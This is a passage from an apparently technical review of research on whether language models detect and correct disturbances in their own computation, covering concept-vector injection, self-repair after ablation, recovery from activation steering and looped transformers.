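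The researchers then combined head outputs from different runs. Suppose the gate heads' outputs come from a run with a vector at word 2, and the router heads' outputs come from a run with a vector at word 7. If the model outputs a position, it is usually 7.

| Share of trials, in per cent | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a vector: model says "none" | 38 | 25 | 24 |
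| Same, gate heads reset to their values without a vector | 82 | 61 | 81 |
| Same, with router outputs also taken from an injected run | 76 | 54 | 74 |
| Without a vector: model names a position | 11 | 37 | 12 |
| Same, gate heads given their values from an injected run | 42 | 69 | 63 |
| Crossed runs: model names the router heads' position | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Crossed runs: model names the gate heads' position | 3 | 3 | 5 |

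The third row matters most for self-representation. The router heads supply the location of the change, but the model still mostly outputs "none" when the gate heads are reset. Location information alone is therefore not enough to produce a report.

The paper includes two controls. In one, the researchers replaced a listed word with the concept word itself and injected nothing. The models named that position in 1% to 11% of trials, so an odd word in the list does not explain the results. In the other, the researchers injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors. Accuracy was 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and zero in Gemma, and the models named positions no more often than they did without any injection. The researchers take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance.

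The comparison with random directions favors the concepts. The researchers screened a whole vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, but they did not screen the random directions. They also tested concepts from the bottom of a shortlist of 3,000 that had passed a first round of screening. On these, accuracy with ordered digits was 21% in Llama and 18% in Gemma, but only 1.7% in Qwen, not far above Qwen's result for random directions. The models seem sensitive to some directions, but not to those of many concepts.

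The effect of an injection on a head's attention depends on how much it changes a position's key and how well that change lines up with the head's query. Further measurements suggest that the alignment with the query better explains why some concepts are located well and others poorly. In the gate heads, well-located concepts changed the keys only 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as poorly located ones, but the change lined up with the query 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. The score of the token after the altered word rose 1.8 to 5.3 times as much.

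### MLP features and attention heads

One study attributes detection to MLP features and the other to attention heads. The tasks explain much of this difference. In the experiment with Gemma 3 27B, the vector is also present at the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its answer, so an MLP block can read it there without information from other positions. In the ten-word task, the vector is at a single earlier word, and only attention can bring information about it to the last position.

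The studies also differ in which components they examined. The ten-word study examined attention heads because its task requires them, and left open what the MLP blocks do. The work on Gemma 3 27B tested attention too. None of the 50 most promising heads helped predict which concepts the model would detect, but attention layers as a group seem to help carry the signal.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* also criticizes the Gemma study's methods. Transcoders only approximate the network, so the features they reveal may not be the ones the network uses, and the study relied on another language model to grade free-form answers. These problems cast some doubt on the individual gates and carriers, but less on layer 45, because the researchers found that layer by replacing the outputs of the network's own blocks.

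The injections also differed. The ten-word study added its vectors in the first or fourth layer, at three to six times the length of the original activation. The largest model it tested has 12 billion parameters. The two circuits may therefore be different mechanisms for different disturbances, or parts of one larger mechanism. Running the ten-word task on Gemma 3 27B and intervening on both kinds of component would help distinguish these possibilities.

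Even with these gaps, the two studies show that a feedforward network can contain a mechanism that detects and reports a disturbance in the network's lower layers. In Gemma 3 27B, the signal travels from the injection to the first gates in only eight layers, and the whole path fits into a single pass. This contradicts the claim that such a network cannot observe anything about its own computation. However, the networks in these studies detect a change that an experimenter made, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the setting as highly artificial.

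### Whether the circuits represent the model's state

A model that detects a disturbance may or may not represent it as its own state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues for what it calls a functional metacognitive interpretation, in which detecting an anomaly is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. It uses the experiments with reset gate heads as evidence that the model does not translate the disturbance directly into words. If the network translated the disturbance directly into a number, the router heads' information should have been enough to produce that number.

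That argument shows that the computation has more than one step, but not that any step concerns the model's own state. Many ordinary tasks would need the same two steps. For example, a model asked which of ten words is misspelled, if any, must work out whether there is an error and where it is. If the same gate and router heads did this too, they would look like general machinery for finding the odd one out. The control with concept words doesn't settle this, because its prompt was still about injected vectors rather than odd words.

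Singh and colleagues would want more than an extra step, because they see no reason to call a circuit introspective if it works like the feature detectors behind ordinary behaviour. The features in Gemma look rather ordinary by that standard. Its carriers respond to geology and interjections, and its top gate responds to phrases like "can't say no". Singh and colleagues still cite the Gemma study as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want.

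The results count against the simplest deflationary explanation, that the model reports tampering whenever an activation vector is too long. In Gemma, the length of a concept's vector hardly predicts whether the model detects it, and in the ten-word task random vectors of the same length were not reported. But a large set of detectors for particular directions, connected to a default "No", would produce the same reports without needing to represent anything as a state of the model.

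The evidence is mixed on whether Gemma's gates show the signs of a genuine representation that Singh and colleagues suggested. The gates are fairly general, since they respond to hundreds of concepts and to vectors in opposite directions, but Gemma never detected 63 of the 500 concepts. Neither study shows that other parts of the network use the gates' signal for anything besides the report. The constant vector that greatly improved detection barely changed Gemma's ability to recognise false statements.

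It is also unclear whether the circuit detects altered activations or only a topic that is out of place, because Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought when Singh and colleagues had manipulated only the prompt. Measuring the gates in layer 45 during such trials would show whether the circuit also responds to the prompt alone. If the prompt suppresses the gates as an injection does, they track an out-of-place topic, whatever its source. If the gates stay active, the false reports come from somewhere else, and the circuit is more specific to altered activations than the model's reports are.

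## Whether a model can correct its own computation

A network that detects a disturbance in its lower layers may still be unable to correct it. Slaoui (2026), in *S-AI-Recursive*, claims that a network that computes its output in a single pass has no way to reconsider its intermediate results. On this view, an error in one layer carries through to the output, and any correction must come from outside, for instance from a prompt that makes the model write out its reasoning.

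Whether this is true depends on what counts as correction.

- *Overwriting.* A later layer cancels or outweighs what an earlier layer wrote.
- *Compensation.* When one component fails, the output of others changes so that the failure matters less.
- *Detection and recomputation.* The network registers that a result is wrong and works it out again.

A transformer can easily overwrite its earlier results. As in the earlier example of "bank", layer 30 can correct what layer 10 wrote by subtracting layer 10's vector from the residual stream and adding the right one.

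Recomputation is harder because the pass cannot return to layer 10, so a higher layer must be able to do the same work. The architecture permits this, but training may not have produced such a layer. In the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" was still in the text when the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model. A higher layer that also linked Dallas to Texas could have restored the right state, but the model answered "Sacramento". The error carried through to the output, as we would expect from Slaoui's claim, though this is a single case with a strong intervention.

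### When a component is removed

Language models often compensate when one of their layers is disrupted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with that layer's output on other prompts. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the most likely token. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late MLP blocks that normally lower that token's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

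Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. They also identified two mechanisms behind it, neither of which requires the model to detect that anything is missing.

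One cause of self-repair is normalisation. Before the network computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor is smaller and the other contributions end up larger. By a rough estimate, this explains up to 30% of self-repair. Another cause is reduced erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x rather than x.

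In other cases, backup components seem to take over when others are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the name. Removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. The lead collapses if the researchers also fix the outputs of the heads their method selects as backups to what they were before the removal. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not expose the same backups, so these backups respond to the loss of particular components rather than to damage in general.

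A backup can do this without representing the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Their models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each of four models one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much another component r supported the correct verdict:

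E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part of r's contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. With the invented values own = 1 and γ = −3, r contributes −2 at normal strength, so it opposes the verdict. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. r follows the same rule throughout, but to an experimenter who compared only the normal and damaged networks, it would seem to compensate for the damage.

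Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely a component's input weights matched the signal, so the connection exists before any damage. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads tested followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the share of negative slopes may differ elsewhere. But their results show that compensation can be a response to a weaker signal, whether damage or a different prompt weakened it.

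Rushing and Nanda speculate about a mechanism that would come closer to self-monitoring. An early layer may write a signal into the residual stream that a task needs doing. The first head able to do the task would then do it and mark it as done. If an experimenter removed that head, the mark would not appear and a later head would do the task. Such a mark would represent the network's own progress. Their evidence includes a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, but that head may only be responding to the presence of the answer. To test this, an experimenter could remove the name-copying heads and write "Mary" into the stream by another route. If the backup heads stay inactive, they are responding to the name rather than to a record of progress.

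### When the input is damaged

Removing a component puts a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, but networks do receive damaged text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers replaced. The networks often still predicted the right continuation, without having been trained to recover from errors.

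The researchers copied activations from the undamaged sequence into the damaged run to see where recovery takes place. In a ten-layer network, copying helped most at the damaged positions in the lowest layer. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at those positions made almost no difference, and it helped mainly at undamaged positions and at the position where the network makes its prediction. The network may have repaired the damaged positions by then, or it may have stopped using them. Either way, it need not detect that a number is wrong, because the remaining numbers determine the pattern.

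In five pretrained language models, a probe on the first layer's output predicted fairly well which damaged prompts would lead to wrong answers. The experiments do not show that the models themselves use this information.

### Recovery from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report corrections that appear in a model's written output. They asked models to explain everyday and technical topics while strengthening an unrelated feature at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability, although the researchers were still steering it.

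With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% of its answers the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the models' 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count misses any recovery that a model doesn't announce in words.

The researchers then found 26 features that respond differently when an answer is paired with its own question than when it is paired with another. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features of similar activity did not reduce the rate of successful recovery. First attempts were about as good as before, so the 26 features seem to affect whether the model restarts, not how well it answers. But three quarters of the restarts remained, and about half of the features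 were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, so McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

In a further control, the researchers took the beginnings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. Rereading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model need not notice the steering, and steering makes a restart less likely.

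Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text:

| What the steered text follows | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 8.7 |
| A passage on the right topic, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal processes that counteract the steering. Selection may also contribute, because the texts in the last row come from episodes where the model had already recovered, while the others are new samples.

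When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The models that Rivera and Africa trained to detect injected vectors had the opposite combination of abilities, since they detected the vectors but did not resist them.

### Correction through written text

When a model writes out a failed attempt, the next pass can reprocess it from the first layer up, which is not possible within a single pass. But Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that early language models could rarely correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often did worse after revising it. Zhang and colleagues review this work in their paper on the introspection threshold and cite another study in which models often failed to correct an error even when told where it was.

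One likely reason is that a model with the same weights tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model gets 80% of problems right at first and a second attempt repeats half of its mistakes, the second attempt gives the same wrong answer in 10% of all cases. Outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, does not share the model's mistakes.

Reasoning models, which came later, recheck their work far more often. In the middle of a chain of thought, they question a step, drop an attempt and try another method. This can work without any information about internal states. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) note that a model can always check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing results. Rechecking does not always help, however. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which flawed reflection led reasoning models to reinforce their errors.

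It is difficult to tell whether a reasoning model backtracks because of what it wrote or because of its internal states. As a control, McKenzie and colleagues removed the steering, which changed the cached states behind the same words. Ordinary reasoning has no steering to remove, so an experimenter would have to alter the states behind a written step directly, for instance by patching in states from a run in which the step was correct. If the model then backtracked less often, its decision would depend on more than the words.

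### Running the same layers again

Some newer designs avoid the problem by sending activations back through the network. *Looped transformers* run the same layers several times before choosing a token. Ouro, a family of small open models, usually runs its whole stack four times, so a version with 48 layers performs 192 layers of computation per token. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final state back as the next input instead of a word, and may repeat this several times before producing more text.

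Loops let a model revise its earlier results. If layer 6 computes on the first run that "bank" means a river bank, layers 1 to 5 can use that result on the second. Layer 10 can also replace a wrong result, and layers 11 to 29 then run again with the right one. A looped network reuses the same weights to do this, whereas a standard network would need a second copy of layer 10's abilities in a later layer. Slaoui's claim therefore does not apply to a pass that contains loops.

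Mozer and colleagues argue that a looped transformer still cannot track a changing situation indefinitely, because it processes all positions of a training text in parallel. Each update therefore moves the state upwards, as in a standard transformer. If every update takes one level of the unrolled stack, a network with 192 levels cannot make a 193rd update. More loops only raise this limit, although some tasks allow shortcuts.

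Removing the limit would require feeding the output from the top of the network at one position into the bottom at the next, which would mean giving up parallel training. Some but not all latent-reasoning models can track a state this way. The limit matters for long chains of updates, but revising one mistaken result might take only a second run.

Chen and colleagues tested whether looped models monitor themselves better with more loops, using Ouro models with one to eight loops. They asked the models to judge whether answers were safe or mathematically correct, and trained probes to make the same judgements from the models' activations. With more loops, the models' stated judgements improved and came closer to the probes' accuracy, but the gap narrowed partly because the probes got worse. In the mathematics test, a different model had written the answers, so the test measured a general ability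 to check answers rather than self-monitoring.

Chen and colleagues also repeated Lindsey's concept injection, adding vectors for 50 concepts at different loops. The models detected an injection more often the closer it was to the final loop, but they named the concept more accurately only when the injection was in the final loop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not attend to their internal states continuously as they loop.

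Another explanation is that later loops remove a concept that doesn't belong, so a missing report could indicate successful correction. Measuring how much of the vector survives to the last loop would help distinguish these explanations. The successes in the final loop are also hard to interpret, because the vector can push the model directly towards the concept's name at that point.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) looked for signs in Ouro's activations that an answer would be correct. On logic problems, a probe scored the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before Ouro had stated any answer. Between a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. However, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text also contains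 much of the information.

In a separate test, a probe picked the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, it succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. Information about which answer is best therefore becomes easier to read as the model loops, but similar probes also work on a standard transformer. Kirin stresses that these results do not show that the model uses the information. Giving more loops to questions that a probe marked as hard did not improve the answers.

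Neither study shows better self-monitoring in looped models, and both used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro has a trained gate that can determine when to stop looping, which would allow a more direct test. On the Dallas prompt, an experimenter could replace the intermediate result Texas with California after the first loop. If later loops restored Texas, the network would have revised an intermediate result within a single pass. If the gate also allowed more loops than usual, the network would have detected that its computation was unfinished. The experiment would need a comparison with an equally large change that leaves the answer correct, because the gate might respond to any unusual state.
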